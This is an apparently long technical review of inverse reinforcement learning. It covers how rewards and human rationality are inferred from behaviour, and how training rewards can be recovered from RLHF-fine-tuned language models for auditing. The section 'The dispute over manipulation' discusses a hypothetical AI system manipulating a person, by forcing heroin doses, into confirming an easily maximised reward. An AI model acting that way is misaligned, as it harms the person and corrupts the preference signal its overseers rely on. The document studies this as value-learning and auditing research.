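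Comparing different kinds of feedback may also expose a conflict. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops into one posterior, with a separate likelihood for each. They report that the remaining uncertainty helps show whether the types of feedback agree. For instance, if Alice's written rewards suggest that she dislikes grass, but she never stops the robot on grass without a sandpit, an observer has reason to question the features. A missing feature could still distort what the observer infers from every type of feedback in the same way.

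### Information that only the expert had

The missing feature may be something the expert saw but nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time, even though they may have been right every time.

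The data cannot show which explanation is correct. Benac and colleagues assume the experts are nearly optimal and ask how much hidden information would be needed to explain their actions. Their method first fits one reward to all the recorded behaviour, using maximum causal entropy IRL. It then freezes this reward and adds a separate adjustment for each trajectory, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small and confined to a few regions. The total size of an adjustment measures how much information may be missing.

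Benac and colleagues tested the measure on navigation tasks in which the expert knew which way to turn but the observer saw only the expert's position. The measure averaged about 1.2 when one hidden binary variable determined a single turn, 1.1 when one variable determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent variables each determined a turn. It therefore increased with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of ambiguous turns. In a cancer treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's state.

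On real intensive care records, ordinary IRL with all the recorded variables matched 63% of clinicians' treatment decisions, and the adjustments increased this to 89%. The increase is not very informative by itself, because the method fits each adjustment to the same trajectory it then explains. The average size of the adjustments is more interesting, at 5.6 with all the recorded variables and 13.7 with only the time step. Adding variables that predict little hardly changed the second figure. But Benac and colleagues do not recover the missing information, and their method would also treat any real mistakes by the clinicians as missing information.

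An observer of a trained policy is in a better position than someone with hospital records, because she can usually list the policy's inputs and test whether changing one changes the action. But these tests don't show what Alice noticed when she approved the behaviour. If Alice rejected a route because the robot was noisy there, and the observer has only a map of the robot's movements, the reason is missing from the data, just as blood pressure was.

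### Rewards the designer could not have written

Even with the right environment and features, the observer can be wrong about which alternatives the designer considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she considered both would infer that she prefers flashy packaging and higher prices.

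For written rewards, suppose Alice dislikes grass as in w1, but her company's reward template contains a fixed time penalty that stops the robot from taking a route of six cells. She can get only route B, with 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells, or route E, with 4 grass cells. She chooses B because it has less grass. An observer who knows these options and considers only w1 and w3, with equal prior probability and β = 1, gives w1 a probability of 66%. If the observer instead thinks the options were A and B, B looks like the worse choice for someone who dislikes grass, because A has none, and the observer gives w1 only 12%.

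Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by two criteria: how the assumed set of options relates to the real one, and whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They tested five classes in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 cells, with six pairs of option sets per class in each world. A simulated person chose the best demonstration available to her, and the robot inferred her weights for lava and for each time step. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so it can be negative:

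| Options the robot assumes | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | yes | 0.04 | not reported |
| All the real ones and others | yes | −0.04 | not reported |
| Some real ones and others | yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| All the real ones and others | no | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Some real ones and others | no | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors did not change what the robot did. The last class had by far the highest mean regret because of a few extreme cases. It is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers, as in Alice's choice of B. In one such case, the person picked the less bad of two poor paths, and the robot inferred that she wanted long paths with a lot of lava.

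The first two rows have regrets of equal size and opposite sign, because swapping the real and assumed options turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both errors are equally likely and the person makes the same choice either way. A particular error can still be harmful, because the regrets don't cancel for an observer who always errs in one direction.

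They recommend assuming a large set of options, which makes the last class less likely. The figure of −0.04 is too small to show that extra options help, given a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs. An extra option can also do harm if the person never had it. In Alice's case, an observer who assumes that A, B and E were all possible gives w1 a probability of 20%, which is better than 12% but still far below 66%. The trajectory version of IRD in effect makes this assumption.

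Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, and they generated most of the option sets at random. In one case that was more realistic, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot inferred her reward as if she had also rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

The error is easy to detect when the person chooses something the robot thought impossible. If the observer believes Alice could write only linear rewards but Alice writes a curved one, the observer's list of possible rewards must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe policy. If Alice's choice is on the list, the observer has no such warning and needs a record of the tools and templates Alice used, or has to ask Alice whether she knew she could have written a reward that led to route A.

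## Whether rationality and reward can be inferred together

An observer who distrusts every standard behavioural model could try to infer both the right model and the reward from the same behaviour. If a robot keeps taking the second-best route, for instance, she might work out both what it is trying to do and how bad it is at doing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails without further assumptions, however much behaviour she sees and however strongly she prefers simple explanations.

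### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a planner p and a reward R. The planner maps any reward to a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. It serves as a behavioural model, but the observer doesn't know it. She knows the environment and the complete policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

In the six-cell yard the robot takes the detour, and very different pairs are compatible with that:

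| Planner | Reward | Why the robot takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | target 10, grass −4, dirt −1 | It has the highest return |
| Anti-rational | target −10, grass 4, dirt 1 | It has the lowest return |
| Indifferent | zero everywhere, or anything else | The planner returns the detour for every reward |
| Greedy | 1 for each action on the detour, 0 for other actions | Each step has the highest immediate reward |

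The indifferent planner is enough to prove their first theorem, that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward. The anti-rational row is an instance of a general rule. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as if it were its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so if p and R explain a policy, −p and −R explain it too.

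Observing the same agent in a second environment helped distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping, but it may not help separate the agent's rationality from its reward. An anti-rational robot with the reversed reward behaves like a rational robot with the original reward in every environment.

Acting under this ambiguity can lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a system has to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. Either choice could lose it 2 points, the maximum. Tossing a coin lowers the expected loss to 1, and no policy guarantees less.

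### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The indifferent planner looks like a contrived explanation, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A short program can apply a planner to a reward and so recover the policy from any compatible pair. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
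2. A short program can also turn the policy into the indifferent pair, by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. Similar programs produce the greedy pair and its mirror image. These pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest compatible ones.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short program too, so (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R).

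Suppose an observer's prior halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit in its program. If the intended pair's program is 100 bits longer than the indifferent pair's, the observer favours the indifferent pair by a factor of about 10³⁰. Both pairs predict every action correctly, so no observation will change these odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments rather than a proof. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every human bias. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, which the planner must also include. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change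 her mind. A split that matches someone's judgement therefore contains information that the policy does not. The conjecture is plausible, but the negative result does not depend on it, because even if the intended pair were also among the simplest, a preference for simplicity would still not single it out.

The proofs depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the program for the intended pair is a single character. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions above never add more than c bits. "Among the simplest" and "about as complex" then mean within c bits. How small c should be is a matter of judgement. Even at c = 10, a pair and its mirror image could differ by 10 bits, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 under the prior above. But there is no reason to expect the intended pair to have the shorter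 program, since a program that looks for a minimum is about as long as one that looks for a maximum.

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. A measure that includes running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. It doesn't rule out the greedy pairs either, provided that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Penalising only complex rewards favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all these pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the same tricks work for many other measures, but they don't prove it for all of them.

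They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

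His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only enables a machine to imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine has to know which of her actions were mistakes, and the usual standard of predictive accuracy does not help identify them. He therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", and he doubts that writing one down is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right, but he does not expect it to cover designing a city or running a company. Skalse and Abate similarly think that only very narrow domains might allow a behavioural model with no errors.

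One reader replied to Christiano that when a preference is unclear, a system could fall back on another rule, such as preserving the person's ability to act. This would limit the damage only if the system detected that the preference was unclear, which it would not do if its prior had already committed it to the wrong split between rationality and reward.

A wrong split of behaviour into rationality and reward can even predict that behaviour more accurately than a split closer to the truth. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every time, but small errors in its details could bring it below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable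 to object that the second model would also predict how she goes about the task, but they point to a discouraging precedent in which programs that predicted text from the preceding words had done better than programs that modelled grammar.

The person with the boring task would reveal her goal if she were offered a short cut. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case in which new situations don't help. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it at all, and both theories predict his choices well across many hypothetical situations. People decide between them using what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans mention giving special weight to choices people make after long reflection as a possible solution, but note that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm remains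 difficult.

Joint inference can succeed when the observer considers only a few planners. In another of their examples, a woman has nine days to do a tedious task and waits until the last one. One observer assumes that she is optimal apart from random errors, and infers both the reward for finishing and the amount of error. After six days this observer is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does the task, the observer attributes all her behavior to error, and the estimated reward returns to roughly where it started. A second observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the immediate future, and never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

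The second observer avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because none of her planners is anti-rational or indifferent. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues also restrict the planner, assuming that it alternates between planning and acting, which lets them infer goals even from plans that fail. The main risk with such methods is that the real planner is not among those they consider.

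### The dispute over manipulation

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) had made the stronger claim that a robot in cooperative IRL, the model behind Carey's example, would manipulate the human into confirming whichever reward is easiest to maximise.

Jessica Taylor replied with a counterexample. Suppose a system assigns a 40% chance to a person liking heroin, in which case a dose is worth 5 to her, and a 60% chance to her disliking it, in which case a dose is worth −5. In the system's model, she reports her preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it has given her the drug. A dose is then worth −1 on average and provides no extra information, so the system does not give her one. Christiano added that he could not construct any Bayesian system that manipulates people in this way, as long as its model treats their preferences as fixed before it acts.

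Armstrong answered that a system might assume the person is perfectly rational and correctly predict that she would ask for more heroin after a forced dose. It would then conclude that she likes heroin in those circumstances. Both sides seem partly right. This system has no incentive to change her answer, because it predicts before acting that she would like the drug if forced to take it. But it still harms her, because its planner wrongly treats her as perfectly rational.

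Taylor and Christiano disagreed less about the underlying difficulty. Taylor thought the biggest problem was that even unlimited data might not identify the correct combination of preferences and irrationality. For example, the data may not distinguish people who like apples from people who don't but irrationally act as if they did. Christiano was also sceptical that anyone could build the required model of how preferences lead to behaviour.

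### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few weak assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward for some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

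They modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. In their first method, they trained the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour on 1,000 other maps. Their second method used no known rewards from the demonstrator. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour on all 8,000 maps.

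The maps were 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells had non-zero rewards. There were twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, some with random errors and some without. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would get by using the inferred reward. On average, the first method reached 89.5% and the second 86.4%. The same kind of network reached 79.7% when trained to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when trained to assume optimality.

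However, the network is itself an imperfect planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the learned ones reached between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator, and it reached only about 9% with a Boltzmann-rational one. Over all twelve demonstrators it averaged 71.9%, well below both learning methods.

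They also tried the second method without first training the network to be optimal. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly on new maps | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
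| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult. The method that predicted actions best inferred almost useless rewards, and the one that predicted them worst inferred the best rewards. The experiment illustrates Christiano's point, because accuracy did not show which division of behavior into rationality and reward was right. Most of the success in inferring rewards came from starting with an optimal planner.

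### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Biased behaviour is sometimes at least as good evidence of the reward as rational behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. For example, optimism changes the outcome probabilities, loss aversion changes the rewards, and short-sightedness changes the discounting.

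In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, they compared observers who knew exactly how the demonstrator planned. For every kind of bias except loss aversion, some degree of it led to better inference than perfect rationality did. A rational agent often does the same thing under different rewards, whereas a biased one may not. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. Calculated from the reported log loss, the typical probability that the observer gave the correct reward was 50% for the short-sighted driver and 25%, no better than a guess, for the other. (These are geometric means.)

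The benefit depends on the observer having the right model of the demonstrator. If she assumed that a biased demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, her inference could be worse than if she had ignored the behaviour and kept her prior. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even if she was wrong about its strength. All the demonstrators were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, an experimenter cannot choose which biases a person has or check the inferred reward against what the person really wants.

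### A known training algorithm and an unknown designer

None of these works covers the case where a person writes a reward and a machine learns from it, so what follows extends their arguments to that case. The two-step scheme has two planners. The designer turns her intended reward into a written one, and the learning algorithm then turns the written reward into a policy.

The developer has the training program, which changes the policy to increase the expected return, so it is neither anti-rational nor indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this kind of evidence in their example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money, or she may want her opponent to win because she is attracted to him. If she calls because her cards make a win likely, she wants the money. If she calls because his confident play suggests that she will lose, she wants him to win. The call is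 the same in both cases, but an observer who knows the algorithm behind it can tell what she wants. They warn that this works only if the observer correctly understands what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is hard to do when the algorithm is a human brain's. It is much easier for a training program, where the reward is the number that the program is written to increase.

The developer can also test the program by making up thousands of rewards, training a policy on each and examining the results. Shah and colleagues needed 7,000 examples with known rewards, which would be hard to collect from people, but the developer needs only computing time to generate them. Such tests would also expose a sign error in the code. The argument about planners therefore has almost no force for a developer at this step, though she still faces the ordinary ambiguity among rewards that lead to the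 same policy.

An outsider who knows only that a policy came from reinforcement learning can exclude the mirror image if she trusts the code. But she has to infer the discount factor, the exploration method and the length of training along with the reward. Her problem resembles the example of the tedious task, in which the observer chose from a short list of planners. However, Skalse and Abate's robustness theorems show that even a small error in the discount factor can matter a great deal.

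We have no program to read for the designer, so her choice of reward can be split into rationality and intended reward in the same ways as before. Alice may dislike grass and write sensible rewards, she may like grass and write perverse ones, or she may write w1 regardless of what she wants. The likelihood in IRD allows all three. It depends on β and the intended weights w only through their product, so β with w and −β with −w give the same probability to every reward she could write, in every environment. Setting β = 0 gives the indifferent designer, whose choice of reward does not depend on w.

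IRD excludes the last two by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Suppose instead that an observer gives a 1% probability to Alice being perverse, with β = −1 rather than 1, and considers only w1 and its reverse, which the observer initially thinks are equally likely. After Alice writes w1 in the environment with routes A and B, the probability of w1 is 81%. After ten such environments it is about 99%, but it can never exceed 99% because no reward Alice writes can lower the 1% probability that she is perverse.

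Few people would object to assuming that designers try to write good rewards. The harder cases involve designers who are neither perverse nor perfect. Alice would write the same 0 for lava whether she forgot about it or doesn't mind it. Christiano's question is whether that 0 is a mistake or a preference. IRD relies on the prior to answer this, and elsewhere assumes that Alice makes large mistakes less often than small ones. An observer can dispute both choices, but the written reward cannot show whether they are right. This observer also sees only the few rewards that Alice wrote, while the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument knows the complete policy.

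Christiano's exception for narrow domains is somewhat reassuring, because writing a reward for a robot in a yard is more like driving across town than designing a city, and Alice can watch the robot and correct her errors. The exception becomes less applicable as the task grows.

The observer could also study designers directly. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a known goal and recorded the rewards they wrote. Shah and colleagues' first method needs this kind of data, but far more of it. Such data would help only if experts write rewards for their own goals the same way they do for an assigned one. If they do, even their bad habits, such as ranking states without adding up rewards, could be useful evidence, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

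When a language model writes the reward, as in Eureka, the observer can run the model on as many tasks as she likes to learn how it turns a request into a reward. She still can't run such tests on the person who made the request.

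## Recovering rewards from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the trained policies so far have been robots in small worlds. Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, often with a written reward that is itself a trained model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. It is hard to tell from the reward model's weights which properties of a response it rewards, and outsiders usually have no access to it. Several research groups have therefore tried to recover the reward from the language model's responses.

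### The reward implied by two sets of probabilities

Without any restraint, training can produce odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the probability after training. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

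Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) − λ Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. A little more probability on y adds reward at a rate of R(x, y) and adds to the penalty at a rate of λ log( π / π₀ ) + λ, so the difference between these two rates must be the same for every response. Therefore

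R(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant that can differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. Solving for π gives π₀ exp(R / λ), divided by a normalising constant. This is the rule for a maximum causal entropy agent, with λ instead of α and with the starting model's probabilities as the default instead of equal ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, build their method on this relationship. (Their formula for the reward omits λ, so strictly speaking they recover R / λ.)

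Suppose a prompt has two possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after training | 90% | 10% |
| Log-ratio | 0.59 | −1.61 |

The log-ratios of A and B differ by 2.2, so A's reward is 2.2λ higher than B's. That difference is 2.2 if λ is 1 and 0.22 if λ is 0.1. An observer who doesn't know λ can still compare reward differences across prompts, because λ is the same for all of them. If the log-ratios for another prompt differ by 1.1, the difference in reward there is half as large.

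Because the constant c(x) is unknown, the observer can recover only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. With λ = 1, the rewards for A and B could be 2.2 and 0, or 102.2 and 100. The observer therefore can't tell whether a good answer to one prompt has a higher reward than a bad answer to another. This doesn't matter for a model that answers single prompts, because it can't choose which prompt it receives. It can matter for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, and the formula for single responses doesn't cover that case without changes.

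In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the same equation in the other direction for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In a standard reward model, the odds that people prefer A to B equal the exponential of A's reward minus B's. DPO replaces the rewards with λ times the log-ratios. The constant c(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, so developers can train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the example with λ = 1, the trained model implies that people prefer A in 90% of comparisons.

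Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can therefore compute a reward without training anything. But the formula assumes that training reached the maximum. If training stopped when A had risen to only 70%, the observer would estimate the reward difference as 0.85λ instead of 2.2λ. The formula also returns a reward for almost any two models, even if the second learned by imitating example answers and never had a reward, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a reward existed.

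### Why the starting model matters

The most frequent response need not be the most rewarded one. Suppose that a model refuses a request 90% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, and otherwise complies. The log-ratio is −0.41 for refusing and 1.39 for complying, so training rewarded complying more than refusing. An observer who saw only the trained model and assumed it was an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent would conclude that refusing had the higher reward.

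*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think the starting model's influence is large. Murthy and colleagues gave language models short scenes in which, for example, someone asks an expert how a cake tasted. Each scene states the expert's real opinion as one to five stars, and the language model chooses what the expert would say from four descriptive words and their negations. From these choices, they inferred the weights on three goals: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Their model of speech belongs to the same family as the pragmatic listener in the red apples example.

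They fine-tuned two open models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, on each of two feedback datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or training method.

Murthy and colleagues also applied the method to closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, since it needs only the models' choices. But it takes the three goals as given and infers the weight of each. These weights changed as expected when the researchers instructed the models to be informative or kind, so the weights describe behaviour under particular instructions, not a fixed reward from training.

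### Estimating the reward from samples

An observer who can only sample responses can still estimate the log-ratio. She takes one response from each model for the same prompt and fits a reward that predicts which of the two came from the trained model:

P(y₁ came from the trained model) = exp R(x, y₁) / ( exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂) )

Here R is in units of λ. In the example with answers A and B, the trained model would give A and the starting model B in about 45 of 100 such pairs. The reverse would happen in about 5, and both would give the same answer in about 50. The odds of 45 to 5 imply a reward difference of log 9, or 2.2, as before. Even the correct reward would identify the trained model's answer in only 90% of the pairs that differ, so an accuracy below 100% does not by itself mean the recovered reward is wrong.

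Beigi and colleagues use a version of this formula with four responses from the starting model instead of one, and prove that the unknown constants and the starting probabilities cancel. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and one version of the method in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) arrive at the same formula by treating the trained model's response as the one an expert prefers.

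To test the method, Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn. For each one, they collected 50,000 sets of responses and trained a reward network with 98 million parameters. The rank correlation between recovered and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (In their introduction, they claim at least 0.89 in every case, but 0.89 is the highest value in their results table.) The recovered and known rewards favored the same response in 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. Reducing the number of sets from 50,000 to 5,000 lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79, while increasing the number to 100,000 did not change it. Results were similar with two other models of about the same size.

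These are good results for a method that uses only samples, but they come from the easiest case, in which the experimenters know that training used a single reward model and that the starting model is the right comparison.

### Examples chosen by toxicity

In the earlier *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used maximum margin IRL, which looks for a reward that separates expert examples from the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a known reward from a toxicity classifier. To recover that reward, they trained a linear layer on a language model's internal representation of each text, with a double penalty whenever a toxic text scored higher than a non-toxic one.

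In a preliminary experiment, the models completed sentences with an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 completions were toxic, 217 were non-toxic and 132 were on neither the toxic nor the non-toxic word list. Afterwards, 499 were non-toxic and none were toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues used the trained model's non-toxic completions as expert examples and the earlier model's toxic completions as contrasts. They left out the earlier model's other 349 completions.

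This selection can by itself determine which reward the observer recovers. Suppose training rewarded only short responses, and 30% of responses were toxic both before and after training. In randomly drawn pairs, the trained model's response would be the only toxic one 21% of the time, and so would the starting model's, so the pairs would contain no evidence about toxicity. But if the observer keeps only non-toxic responses from the trained model and toxic ones from the starting model, every pair favours the non-toxic response, and she will recover a penalty for toxicity that training never used.

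In the preliminary experiment, training did remove the toxic words, so the selection exaggerates a real difference. The main experiment is harder to judge because the descriptions of its data differ. In the general description, the method pairs outputs of the two models, but in the training details, each batch has 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, which is the size of the labelled training set. In a control where reinforcement learning had hardly changed the models, the recovered rewards performed at or near chance, which suggests that the labels don't fully explain the results.

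The reported accuracy varies as well. The abstract gives "up to 85%" for predicting human preferences, and the main text gives a higher figure for the larger model. An appendix reports separate results for toxic and non-toxic test sentences, 250 of each, from which we can calculate the overall accuracy:

| | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the main text | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Non-toxic test sentences classified correctly | 99.2% | 74.0% |
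| Toxic test sentences classified correctly | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Overall test accuracy these imply | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The abstract's figure fits the last row for the larger model. The smaller model's recovered reward missed half of the toxic sentences.

All these figures compare the recovered reward with human labels, although the aim was to recover the reward used in training. On the test set, the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the known reward on only 72.0% of sentences. On another 14.6%, the recovered reward was right and the known one was wrong. Those sentences count as successes for a toxicity detector but as errors in recovering the training reward. Training on the known reward gives a model no information about where that reward disagrees with people, so the extra accuracy must have come from elsewhere, such as the labels or what the language model already represented about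 toxic text.

The known and recovered rewards also respond differently to wording. When Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased a polite message about deleting an article, the known reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28. The recovered rewards fell by more than half, from 14.29 to 6.62 for the smaller model and from 18.28 to 7.75 for the larger one.

They saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of IRL. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalised toxic text or rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it may reflect the range of human preferences. But all 60 rewards came from models trained on a single classifier, so the differences show what the method leaves undetermined and are weak evidence of how people differ.

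### Better classification and worse recovery

Patel and colleagues relied less on selection. For each prompt, they took one response from the starting model and one from the trained model, and treated the trained model's response as preferred whether or not it was less toxic. They collected 20,000 such pairs for each of four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. The known reward was again a toxicity classifier.

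Their method focuses on "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. A second part of the reward trains only on these pairs and must separate them by a larger margin or more decisively. The emphasis on failures declines during training. One variant finds failures from its own scores, and another also uses correct toxicity labels.

They prove that the stricter constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. For the maximum margin version, most of the reduction is only a change of scale. Suppose the original constraints require a reward to separate every pair by at least 1 point, and the new ones require 2 points for failures. Doubling any reward that meets the original constraints makes it meet the new ones without changing how it ranks responses. Even a reduction that went beyond scale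 would help only if the correct reward stayed in the set. If the known reward rates two responses as nearly equal, forcing them apart moves the recovered reward away from it.

The experiment with Pythia-410M compared the variants with ordinary maximum margin and maximum entropy IRL. F1 measures how well the reward classifies toxic text. The distance from the known reward ignores differences in scale and level, and by the formula in the main text it runs from 0 to 2:

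| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from known reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

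In the table, the variant without labels classifies toxic text best but is further from the known reward than the ordinary methods are, although the text claims that it comes closest. Only the variants that use labels come closer than the ordinary methods, and an auditor trying to discover an unknown reward would not have such labels. The table is direct evidence that a recovered reward can become a better toxicity classifier while becoming a worse estimate of the reward used in training.

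The choice of prompts also affects the results. Patel and colleagues used only prompts with a high toxicity score, to ensure a strong signal. Every method did worse when there were fewer pairs in which a toxic response became non-toxic. At the lowest shares of such pairs, their own method was no better than the others or slightly worse. An auditor who did not know the model's objective could not choose prompts this way.

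### What a narrower posterior shows

Bou and colleagues infer a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text. They start with a broad Gaussian prior over the weights, split the pairs into five batches, and use the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. They tested the method on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly trained to be less toxic, and on a task where the known reward measured helpfulness.

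As evidence that the ambiguity shrinks, they report the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the posterior covers. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Yet the share of pairs that the reward ranked correctly did not improve (it went from 76.0% to 75.2%), although the reward became somewhat better at scoring single texts. The determinant also combines all the weights, so a large fall can reflect a small change in each one. With 2,000 weights, a fall of 701 would mean that the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by about 16%.

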